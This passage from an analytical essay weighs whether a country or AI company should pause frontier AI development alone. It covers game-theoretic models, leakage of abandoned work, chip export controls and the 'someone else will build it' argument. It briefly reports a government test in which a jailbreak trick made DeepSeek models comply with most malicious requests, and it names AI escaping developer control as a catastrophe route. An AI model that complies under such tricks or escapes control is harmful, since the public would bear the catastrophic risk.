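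That low threshold comes from valuing mutual restraint at five times as much as a successful race. The same paper has an example with different implications. A US government on the verge of building superintelligence thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It builds because the 10% risk is lower than the 20% risk. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. In this example, a controlled American superintelligence is as good as mutual restraint, so the government has little to gain by trusting China. Katzke and Futerman would reply that winning is much less attractive than this, because a race could provoke a war and the winner's own democracy might not survive.

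The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is the least favourable to pausing alone. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer the full shared harm, so a country that holds back alone does not reduce it. Neither country has reason to abandon the baseline pace first if that harm is greater than the expected gain from accelerating, which is the added chance of being first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place.

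Suppose accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 82%, and being first is worth 1 more than being second. The shared cost must be above 0.32 to outweigh that gain. If catastrophe costs 11 (a C of 10 plus the lost win), the threshold is a 2.9% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues' equations give the same result, because their 3.5% risk arises only in the 82% of cases where the country that races alone wins, and 82% of 3.5% is about 2.9%.

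The models differ when the rival accelerates. In the RAND model, the shared harm is then unavoidable, so a country that stays at the baseline pace lowers its chance of being first and gains nothing. No catastrophe in that model is bad enough to justify holding back alone, which is the most extreme form of the weakest-link rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly describes conditions under which players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two countries accelerating might be more dangerous than one. If so, holding back alone does reduce the danger, and a severe enough harm could justify it.

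When the models assume the same stakes, they give very similar conditions for a stable mutual pause. They differ on pausing alone mainly over whether one country's caution makes anyone safer while its rival races.

### When pausing has a price

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is better than a mutual race at any risk above zero, because each country has the same chance of winning either way and the pause removes the danger without delaying the benefits. This amounts to setting K, the cost of a restriction that everyone joins, to zero, so the model can't show whether a joint restriction is worth its cost.

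Suppose each country loses a tenth of the value of winning if it pauses. For equal countries with C at 10, a mutual pause is better than a mutual race if the risk is above about 1%. Above 4.6%, a country would pause if its rival did, and above 18% it would pause even if its rival raced. Between 1% and 4.6%, both countries would benefit from a joint pause, but neither would keep to it without some penalty for leaving.

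The assumption that a paused developer can win with perfect safety is just as generous. At Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk, with C at 10, a country evenly matched with a racing rival is only slightly better off pausing. If its own system still carried a 5% risk after all its precautions, it would do better to race.

A pause might also mean that nobody builds the technology, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes. A country that keeps a mutual pause then gives up any chance of winning, so with C at 10, the catastrophe probability needed to justify keeping the pause is 9.1% instead of 3.5%.

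### More players, more moves and less knowledge

Roussel and colleagues expect additional countries to make a moratorium harder to sustain. Extending their equations to three equal countries raises the threshold from 3.5% to 4.7% if both rivals pause, and from 13.7% to 17.4% if both race. These increases are modest, and the need for all three countries to be willing to pause may be a larger problem.

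Their countries also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that one country thinks C is 10 and the other thinks it is 1, with the risk at 15%. The more worried country then pauses and the other races, each regardless of what its rival does. This is Subversion between equals, and the less worried country wins 82% of the time.

Real countries can change course during the race, which tends to favor restraint. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose accelerating would be worth 0.2 more than holding back if AGI arrived this round. If the chance of arrival is 50% each round, holding back has to yield an extra 0.2 in ordinary returns to be stable. If the chance is 10%, an extra 0.022 is enough. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI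 seems far away, although countries may then see less reason for it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α (alpha), and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β (beta). Both firms can keep to the pace of safety research if the danger of racing reaches a level proportional to α − β. Slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only above a level proportional to α, because the firm gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's. In the paper's examples α is 2 and β is 1, so the danger must be twice as high to justify slowing alone as to justify slowing together. If β were 1.8, the danger would have to be ten times as high.

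At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the leader can find out which one it is in by slowing down and seeing whether its rival does too. In one example, the leader slows until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed. It loses only 1.5% of the value it would have had by racing all along, because its lead was small. But if firms can conceal new systems for a time before deploying them, a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Restraint then remains an equilibrium at these levels of danger only if the period of concealment is short enough.

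Stopping is harder if it is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they stop. Each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each fears that the other might be irrational and never stop. When the danger is high, a rational firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too.

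In one example, disaster would strike after one unit of time on average if the race continued, and news of a stop takes two units to arrive. The firms can stop together if each thinks the other is at least 9% likely to be rational, but a firm will stop first only if it puts that chance at 17% or more. These thresholds are low because disaster is certain if neither firm ever stops. If news arrives in 1.25 units, the threshold for stopping first falls to 13%, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But the threshold for stopping together rises to 11%, because each firm is more tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

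## Estimating how much risk moves to developers who continue

An adopter that expects its rivals to continue still has to estimate how much its own restraint would reduce the risk. That depends on its share of the risk (s), leakage (λ) and its rivals' relative recklessness (m). No source gives exact values for these, but the available evidence is enough to narrow them down.

### The adopter's share

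The United States' share of frontier AI depends on what one counts. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). The United States therefore had 63% of the two countries' combined total.

The US share of computing power is larger. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use. It estimates that strict chip controls would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, increasing the US share of the combined total from 86% to 92%.

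If only advances at the frontier count, the American share is 100%, because every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score.

These differences have a modest effect on the break-even probability for acting alone. If only the adopter's share changes in the earlier worked example, that probability is 19% at a 63% share, 14% at 86% and 12% at 100%.

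A company's share is harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had models within five points of the top score. If we treat these four as equals and ignore all other developers, each has a quarter.

Using training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, can lead to a very different answer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as the Chinese company Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later, scored slightly higher. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative and gives no estimate for most of the newer American models.

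The best measure depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Someone who expects the most capable system to cause it should look at which developers are advancing the frontier. If many systems could each do serious damage, the number of models or the total computing power is a better guide.

### Where the abandoned work goes

When a company stops training new models, it can keep selling the old ones, so its customers leave gradually as those models fall behind. The money they spend elsewhere helps pay for competitors' training. Investors can move their money faster. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Much of that could move from one American company to another, but probably far less would go to China.

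The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would join companies based in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and that those countries would try to attract AI investment while they can. Some developers might not need to move their work, because they could exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model.

When one developer buys fewer chips, they become cheaper for the others, just as Barrett expected fuel to become cheaper for countries outside the Kyoto Protocol. Suppose each 1% fall in price leads other developers to buy 2,000 more chips and manufacturers to make 3,000 fewer. Then for every 5,000 chips the first developer gives up, its competitors buy 2,000 more, which is leakage of 40%. In the short run, leakage is closer to 100%, because the chips already exist and somebody will use them, though not necessarily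 to train frontier models.

Something similar happened in November 2026, when a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Asian data centres began looking for American customers instead. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Other factors may have contributed to the fall.

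Followers also learn from the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how Shanghai researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to improve a model made by Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

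If the leader pauses, followers can keep copying the models it has already released, but they will have no better ones to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In some evidence of this dependence, The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation. If a pause slowed followers enough, leakage would be negative, and the pause would remove more than the adopter's own share of the risk.

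When money, researchers and chips move to a competitor, it is better to ask which of the three would run out first than to add them up. Adding them would count the same resources twice, because the competitor uses the money to hire the researchers and rent the chips. The table works out which would run out first, using invented figures.

| For every 100 units of work abandoned | One company pauses | One country pauses |
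|---|---|---|
| Extra work rivals could pay for | 80 | 40 |
| Extra work they could staff | 70 | 30 |
| Extra work they could find chips for | 75 | 15 |
| Most they could add | 70 | 15 |
| Work they lose by having less to copy | 0 | 10 |
| Leakage (λ) | 70% | 5% |

Suppose the company accounts for a fifth of the risk-creating activity, the country accounts for three-quarters, and each one's rivals are as careful as it is. With the same costs as before, the break-even probability for acting alone is 100% for the company and about 8% for the country.

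Climate economists have much more experience estimating leakage. They usually simulate the world economy with and without a carbon price in some countries, then divide the increase in emissions elsewhere by the reduction in the countries that acted. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%.

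That range is a reasonable starting point for a country that restricts AI, but the actual figure will probably differ. Cement is expensive to ship, while customers can use a foreign AI model over the internet, which makes leakage higher for AI. On the other hand, only a few companies can make the chips needed for frontier training, so governments have a better chance of keeping them from rivals. The simulations also leave out racing. Unlike cement makers, AI developers may keep going because they fear that a competitor will soon become too powerful to challenge.

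The range is a poor guide to a single company's pause, which is more like a steelworks closing while the one next door has spare capacity. Nearly all of the production might then move to the other plant.

### Chip controls as a limit on leakage

In the invented example, the chip shortage keeps the country's leakage low. The United States is trying to create such a shortage in China. The Commerce Department's export-control office says its November rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

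The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licensing rules, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

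The Business Times' sources expect the rule to slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's delayed model could slip into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

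How long this lasts depends on enforcement and on China's own chip industry. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Rhodium Group estimates that under strict controls, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, but five times as much if it expands quickly. Critics such as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argue that the controls push China towards self-reliance.

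Not all of this slowdown counts as reduced leakage, because the controls slow Chinese developers whether or not the United States restricts itself. To estimate λ, one should compare Chinese progress with and without an American pause, assuming the same controls in both cases.

### A lead is time that a pause can spend

A lead can be measured by how many months followers take to match the leader's results. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which was still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so the Chinese model was at least five months behind.

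Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous analysis, in October 2025, put the gap at three months.

The AI Index, by contrast, says the US-China performance gap has "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The index uses Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026), which come from people choosing between two models' answers. Two models can give equally pleasing answers to ordinary questions and still differ a lot on difficult work, so Epoch AI's figures are probably more relevant to catastrophic risk.

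Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and pauses alone for six months. If Chinese developers continue at their previous pace, the lead shrinks to one month. But they might slow down because they have less to copy, or speed up because they gain customers, researchers and chips.

| Chinese pace during the pause | US position after six months | Longest pause before China catches up |
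|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 4 months ahead | 14 months |
| Unchanged | 1 month ahead | 7 months |
| A quarter faster | Half a month behind | 5.6 months |

The starting lead matters just as much. If China's pace did not change, a six-month pause would turn a four-month United States lead, the smallest Epoch AI has recorded, into a two-month deficit. A 14-month lead would shrink to eight months.

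A company can pause for much less time before others catch up. If its nearest competitor is one month behind and it pauses for six months, it loses its lead after the first month and ends the pause five months behind. About four months into the pause, anyone might be able to download a model as good as its latest one.

The adopter might make up some of the lost time after it resumes, because chips keep improving while it waits. But *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on a debate about pausing AI, describes this as a danger, because companies could jump straight to much more powerful systems without the intermediate ones that would have let them find and fix problems gradually.

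### Whether slowing down early wastes the lead

A month of caution probably does more good shortly before the first dangerous systems arrive than years earlier, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and governments have better evidence of what they face. But a country can slow down at that point without being overtaken only if it still has a lead. In a very close race, even a short delay could let a rival finish first, so a government would need to be far more certain of the danger before ordering one. An early pause by one country can therefore increase the total risk by using up its lead when caution does the least good.

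As an invented example, suppose each month of caution lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points now but by 1 point later. An early six-month pause lowers the chance by 1.8 points, but if followers continue at the same pace, it also uses up six months of the lead. If the leader saved those months for later, they would lower the chance by 6 points, so pausing early makes catastrophe 4.2 points more likely than waiting to pause.

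Some people who want to slow AI development support chip controls for a similar reason. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies hold that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept a slower pace only if China slows down at the same time.

However, the leader may never use its lead for caution. In the example, the early pause is better if the chance that the leader would have spent the six months on caution later is below 30%. If followers work at half their previous pace during the pause, the leader loses only three months of its lead, and the threshold rises to 60%.

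There are several reasons to doubt that the leader would slow down later. *Pause For Thought* points out that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is, and that some leading labs' promises to slow down at the right time are more believable than others. An American company with a seven-month lead over China also has little room to slow down if another American company is a month behind it, unless the government makes both slow down. And a government that believes the first country to build self-improving AI will gain a decisive advantage may prefer to use its lead to make sure it wins.

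The argument is strongest against a national pause that comes early, ends before the dangerous period and leaves followers free to catch up at full speed. It has less force against a pause by one company, which has little lead to waste. It also doesn't cover a pause long enough to put the follower far ahead, because the follower would then have time to be cautious. Whether that would be better depends on how careful the follower is.

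### How careful the rivals are

Relative recklessness, m, is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. It may be above 1 for a voluntary pause, since the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to stop. A national rule also stops the country's careless developers, so m should then compare the country's average developer with the foreign developers that take over the work.

When work moves to several rivals, m is the average of their recklessness relative to the adopter's, weighted by how much work each receives. Suppose half goes to a company as careful as the adopter, 30% to one that is 1.5 times as reckless and 20% to one that is four times as reckless. Then m is 1.75, and nearly half of that comes from the most reckless company. If leakage is 70%, as in the example of a company that pauses, λm is about 1.2, so the pause would increase the risk.

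*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides some evidence from safety tests. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model they tested complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The test doesn't establish that m is 12, because it measured how easily people could misuse a finished model, and a catastrophe might instead begin when a system escapes its developer's control or a dangerous one is stolen. The testers also work for a government that is competing with China, and newer models may behave differently. Useful evidence would include how well each developer protects its models from theft, how thoroughly it tests them before internal use, and whether it has ever delayed a release because of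 the results. Written safety policies are weaker evidence, because a company may abandon them under pressure.

A less careful developer can still be less dangerous for a while if its systems are less capable. If work moves to a follower seven months behind, m might therefore be below 1 at first, and it would rise as the follower approached the frontier.

How much chip controls help a country that restricts itself depends heavily on m. Suppose that without controls, the country in the table would have leakage of 20% instead of 5%, because its rivals could find enough chips for all the researchers they hired. If those rivals are as careful as the country's own developers (m = 1), the controls lower the break-even probability only from 10% to about 8%. If the rivals are three times as reckless (m = 3), the controls lower it from 20% to about 9%.

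## Testing the claim that someone else will build it

Some people who build advanced AI assume that rivals would replace everything they gave up. Their argument has four steps:

1. If one developer abstains, somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway.
2. Abstaining therefore changes neither whether the system comes to exist nor how safe it is.
3. Abstaining costs the developer money and influence.
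4. So abstaining has a cost and no benefit.

In the break-even formula, the claim that someone else will build it amounts to setting leakage (λ) and relative recklessness (m) to 1, and the chance that rivals follow (q) to 0. No probability of catastrophe could then justify a lone restriction. Politicians often defend arms sales to oppressive governments with the same kind of argument, which the political theorist James Christensen calls the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*.

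The argument is stronger if the developer is more careful than whoever would replace it. Taking part then makes the world safer, and abstaining would be a mistake even if the developer lost nothing by it. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines a British version of this argument. Ministers defended selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen, by saying the sales gave Britain influence over how the Saudis fought. On this argument, a less scrupulous supplier would have used that influence less well.

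Christensen gives a simple case in which such reasoning seems right. A terrorist is running towards a crowded market, and only Chris is in a position to shoot him. Anne and Ben can each throw Chris a gun, but both guns are so inaccurate that using either would do too much harm to bystanders. Anne's gun is more accurate, and she has good reason to think that Ben will throw his if she doesn't throw hers. Throwing hers therefore reduces the number of people Chris is likely to hit.

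Anne knows who would replace her and what he would do, and if she throws her gun, Ben keeps his. AI developers are rarely in that position. A company that builds a careful system stops its rival from building a careless one only if it takes away the rival's customers and investors or finishes first in a race that only one developer can win. Otherwise it has added a second dangerous project to the rival's.

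### Small contributions and replaced ones

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it if he refused. Glover points out that a hired killer could offer the same excuse. But he thinks the argument is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

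Glover separates the claim that an act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry again. He concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, the same as before.

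*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a similar case in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial very slightly for each of a thousand victims, so that no single torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Likewise, a developer that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe can't treat its contribution as zero just because nobody would notice it.

None of this resolves the case of the chemical weapons scientist, whose contribution is large but replaceable. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the common reply of asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs. A full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if one of them did. Leaving out what others will do gives a different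 answer, which can be disastrous. A country facing a hostile nuclear power might disarm because the world would be better if everyone did, and then be destroyed because nobody else had.

Glover has more confidence in the argument from side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may slightly influence his colleagues. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when each person who sells a falling currency gives others a reason to sell. He admits that side effects don't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might do better to accept.

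Parfit offers a different answer for cases where each of several people could have caused the harm alone. Suppose two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the victim died, but Parfit holds that each acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm. If two companies could each build a dangerous system, they are jointly responsible for the danger even though neither could prevent it by stopping alone. That is a strong reason for the companies to negotiate a joint restriction, but it doesn't make restricting only one of them any more effective.

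### Full and partial substitution

Substitution is full when leakage is 100% and partial when it is lower. Economists have studied substitution most closely in the oil market, where supporters of American drilling have sometimes claimed that foreign producers would replace every barrel left in the ground.

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, explain why this is implausible. Withdrawing oil raises its price, so other producers pump more, but buyers also use less. If a 1% rise in price increases supply by a% and reduces demand by b%, leakage (the share of the withdrawn oil that other producers replace) is a ÷ (a + b). Leakage is 50% when sellers and buyers respond equally, and reaches 100% only if buyers would use just as much oil at any price or producers could supply any amount without a price rise.

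Prest and colleagues then adjust for how polluting the replacement oil is, just as the break-even formula multiplies λ by m. They find that withdrawing a barrel typically prevents 40% to 50% of the emissions that barrel would have caused. They also ran 1.53 million simulations with different assumptions, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) uses the effects of 84 changes to oil production taxes to model a new tax. If only the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, adopted the tax, increased production elsewhere would offset 47% to 73% of the reduction in emissions in the medium term.

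According to The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021), two American courts rejected government drilling plans that relied on a faulty model that overestimated substitution. In one case, the government had assumed that people abroad would use the same amount of oil whatever happened to the supply. An AI company makes the same mistake if it assumes that rivals would win all its customers without raising prices or turning anyone away.

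In other markets too, new suppliers often replace only part of what a seller withholds. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that countries cut off from American weapons would quickly find another supplier. An air force that flies American jets depends on American parts and training. Christensen adds that even if another supplier steps in, losing a competitor is likely to raise prices, so the buyer may get fewer weapons.

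Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing a worker only with their immediate replacement is too simple, because the person who fills a vacancy usually leaves another one behind, which sets off a chain of replacements. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had helped to popularise the idea of replaceability, but *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) warned readers against using it to dismiss a job's impact without detailed analysis. If a talented engineer turns down an AI company, the company might hire someone slightly worse, or hire someone equally good from another AI company, which then has a vacancy to fill.

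The comparison with oil is limited because each barrel does its own damage. If other producers replace half the barrels that one producer withholds, half the damage still occurs. A dangerous AI system, however, may need to be built only once to do its damage. If a rival will eventually build it, the benefit of restricting other developers is that the system arrives later.

### What a delay is worth

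The four-step argument covers whether a system gets built and how safe it is, but not when it arrives. Suppose the leading developer would finish a dangerous system in 24 months and its nearest rival in 27. If the leader abstains, the rival hires some of the leader's staff and rents some of its chips, which saves the rival a month. The rival then finishes in 26 months, so the leader's restraint delays the system by two months.

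We can use invented figures to value those months. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, as in the earlier example of a country, and the system has a 10% chance of causing one. Each month of safety research lowers that chance by 0.3 percentage points. If the system turns out to be safe, it will produce benefits of $500 billion a year. Society treats a loss next year as 3% less bad than the same loss now.

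| Effect of a two-month delay | Value |
|---|---|
| Safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 points | +$180 billion |
| Any catastrophe happens two months later | +$15 billion |
| Any benefits begin two months later | −$75 billion |
| Total | +$120 billion |

The delay is worthwhile if each month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points. But it may not be worthwhile to the developer, because a company that would lose only $1 trillion in a catastrophe gains about $6.5 billion from the delay, far less than the $40 billion that pausing alone cost the company in the first example.

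There are several ways for the delay to be worth nothing, or less than nothing:

- Another developer would have finished in the same month, so the system arrives on time without the leader. The same is true if the developer that abstains was never ahead.
- The rival gains enough staff and chips to finish on the leader's original date.
- Nobody learns anything useful during the extra months. The delay then costs society $60 billion in this example, because it postpones the benefits and leaves the danger as it was.
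- The rival is less careful. If its system has a 10.6% chance of causing a catastrophe at the original date, instead of 10%, the difference cancels out the two months of safety research.

The last possibility is the best reason for a careful developer to stay in the race. If the rival's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the delay would have to last about 17 months to offset the added risk. Five months would be enough if each month of research during the delay lowered the risk by a percentage point. A modest difference in care can therefore matter more than a short delay, if the difference is real.

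### Uncertain replacements

Developers usually can't be sure what their rivals would do. Suppose the leader is 90% sure that somebody else would finish on the same date, but sees a 10% chance that abstaining would delay the system by two years. The expected delay is 2.4 months, which is longer than in the example above. So even a developer that is nearly certain it would be replaced can't conclude from this alone that restraint is worthless.

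Parfit lists ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic. Kagan (2011) considers cases in which one person's choice seems to make no difference, such as buying a chicken from a butcher who orders 25 at a time. Most purchases don't affect the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens, so each purchase adds one on average. Governments and investors may also respond to AI in large steps. Most new entrants might have no effect on them, while one might persuade a government to start its own project.

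Uncertainty about who the replacement would be also matters. Christensen considers a case in which Britain's replacement might be France, which would impose almost no limits on the Saudis, or Australia, which would impose moderately strict ones. Britain could then make matters worse by continuing to sell weapons. He argues that because selling weapons for an unjust bombing campaign is presumably wrong, Britain should have to show that it isn't taking too great a risk of making matters worse.

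The same applies to an AI developer that considers only its most reckless competitor as a replacement. If the replacement is equally likely to build a system with a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe or one with a 7% chance, the average is 11%. That is only one percentage point higher than the developer's own 10%, and a delay of just over three months would offset it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic used the argument

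In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman and several others. Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", as quoted in a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

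The founders soon had similar fears about each other. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a 2017 email in which two of them warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk left and, in OpenAI's words, "started a competitor". That company, xAI, now trains some of the world's largest models.

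Anthropic also came out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the first half of their thesis as the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier. The founders concluded that such companies should be at the frontier.

So a company was founded partly because Google might win, and people who left it then started two more competitors. This looks like one of Glover's spirals. Every new developer gives the others another reason to believe that AI will arrive without them. If they all enter for that reason, their belief comes true partly because they acted on it.

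Developers that enter to displace a more dangerous one may also be wrong about which of them is more dangerous. Suppose four companies each put the danger of their own system at 10% and the danger of anyone else's at 15%. Each thinks it lowers the risk by five percentage points if it wins. If the danger is really 15% whoever wins, none of them lowers it, and they have all given up the chance to avoid it together.

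Entering a race can also speed it up. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational AI system, in 2021 but did not release it widely. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Competition from OpenAI almost certainly brought that announcement forward. Its effect on the pace of the underlying research is less clear, since Google was already a leader in the field and might have reached similar capabilities anyway without releasing them.

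Anthropic's early history gives some support to the claim that someone else will build it. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, so restraint by Anthropic, then a small company, delayed the arrival of popular chatbots by well under a year. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its later growth into one of the leading developers, however, added to the pressure on the others.

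Competing at the frontier also meant the companies needed more money. Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). As a non-profit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. A developer that enters a race to make it safer may have to attract commercial investors to stay in it, and those investors will expect products. Its original reason for entering could still be sound, but it may later act much less carefully than its founders assumed when they compared themselves with Google.

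A developer that builds AI only because others would build it anyway should want rules that make everyone stop. Amodei has written that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, and that these are not enough. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the "least cautious actors" catch up, though one reader reasonably asked who those actors are.

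### Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Many people think some acts are wrong even if somebody else would do them. Glover discusses a version of this view that he names after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world without his help. On this view, what a person does matters as well as what happens, so a developer that thinks its work might kill millions of people should refuse to do it, whatever its rivals are doing.

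Glover answers with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. A strict consequentialist thinks he should accept, because refusing would put his own moral purity ahead of nineteen lives. Williams thought this was far from obvious, because a person who treats his deepest moral feelings as mere inconveniences loses his integrity. Glover replies that we can admire someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong choice.

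The consequentialist reply defends the traveller much more convincingly than it defends most AI developers. The traveller knows that nineteen people will live if he accepts, whereas a developer can only forecast that its rivals would do worse, and it profits from believing that forecast. The developer also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. If it expects to make no difference, it saves no one to offset that wrong, and its defence is that the people it endangers would have been in just as much danger anyway.

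Christensen takes a position between these two. He accepts that displacing a worse participant can sometimes justify contributing to an injustice, but only if the good this does outweighs the harm, including any encouragement it gives to others. He also holds that a participant who gains influence has a duty to use it, up to the point where the burden becomes unreasonable. He concludes that Britain failed this test, because the Saudis went on fighting brutally and Britain gave up the chance to join Germany and Denmark in pressing other countries to stop their sales. An AI developer using the same defence would need to show that it has made its rivals more careful, or a joint restriction more likely, by enough to outweigh what it has added to the race.

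## Deciding whether one company should stop alone

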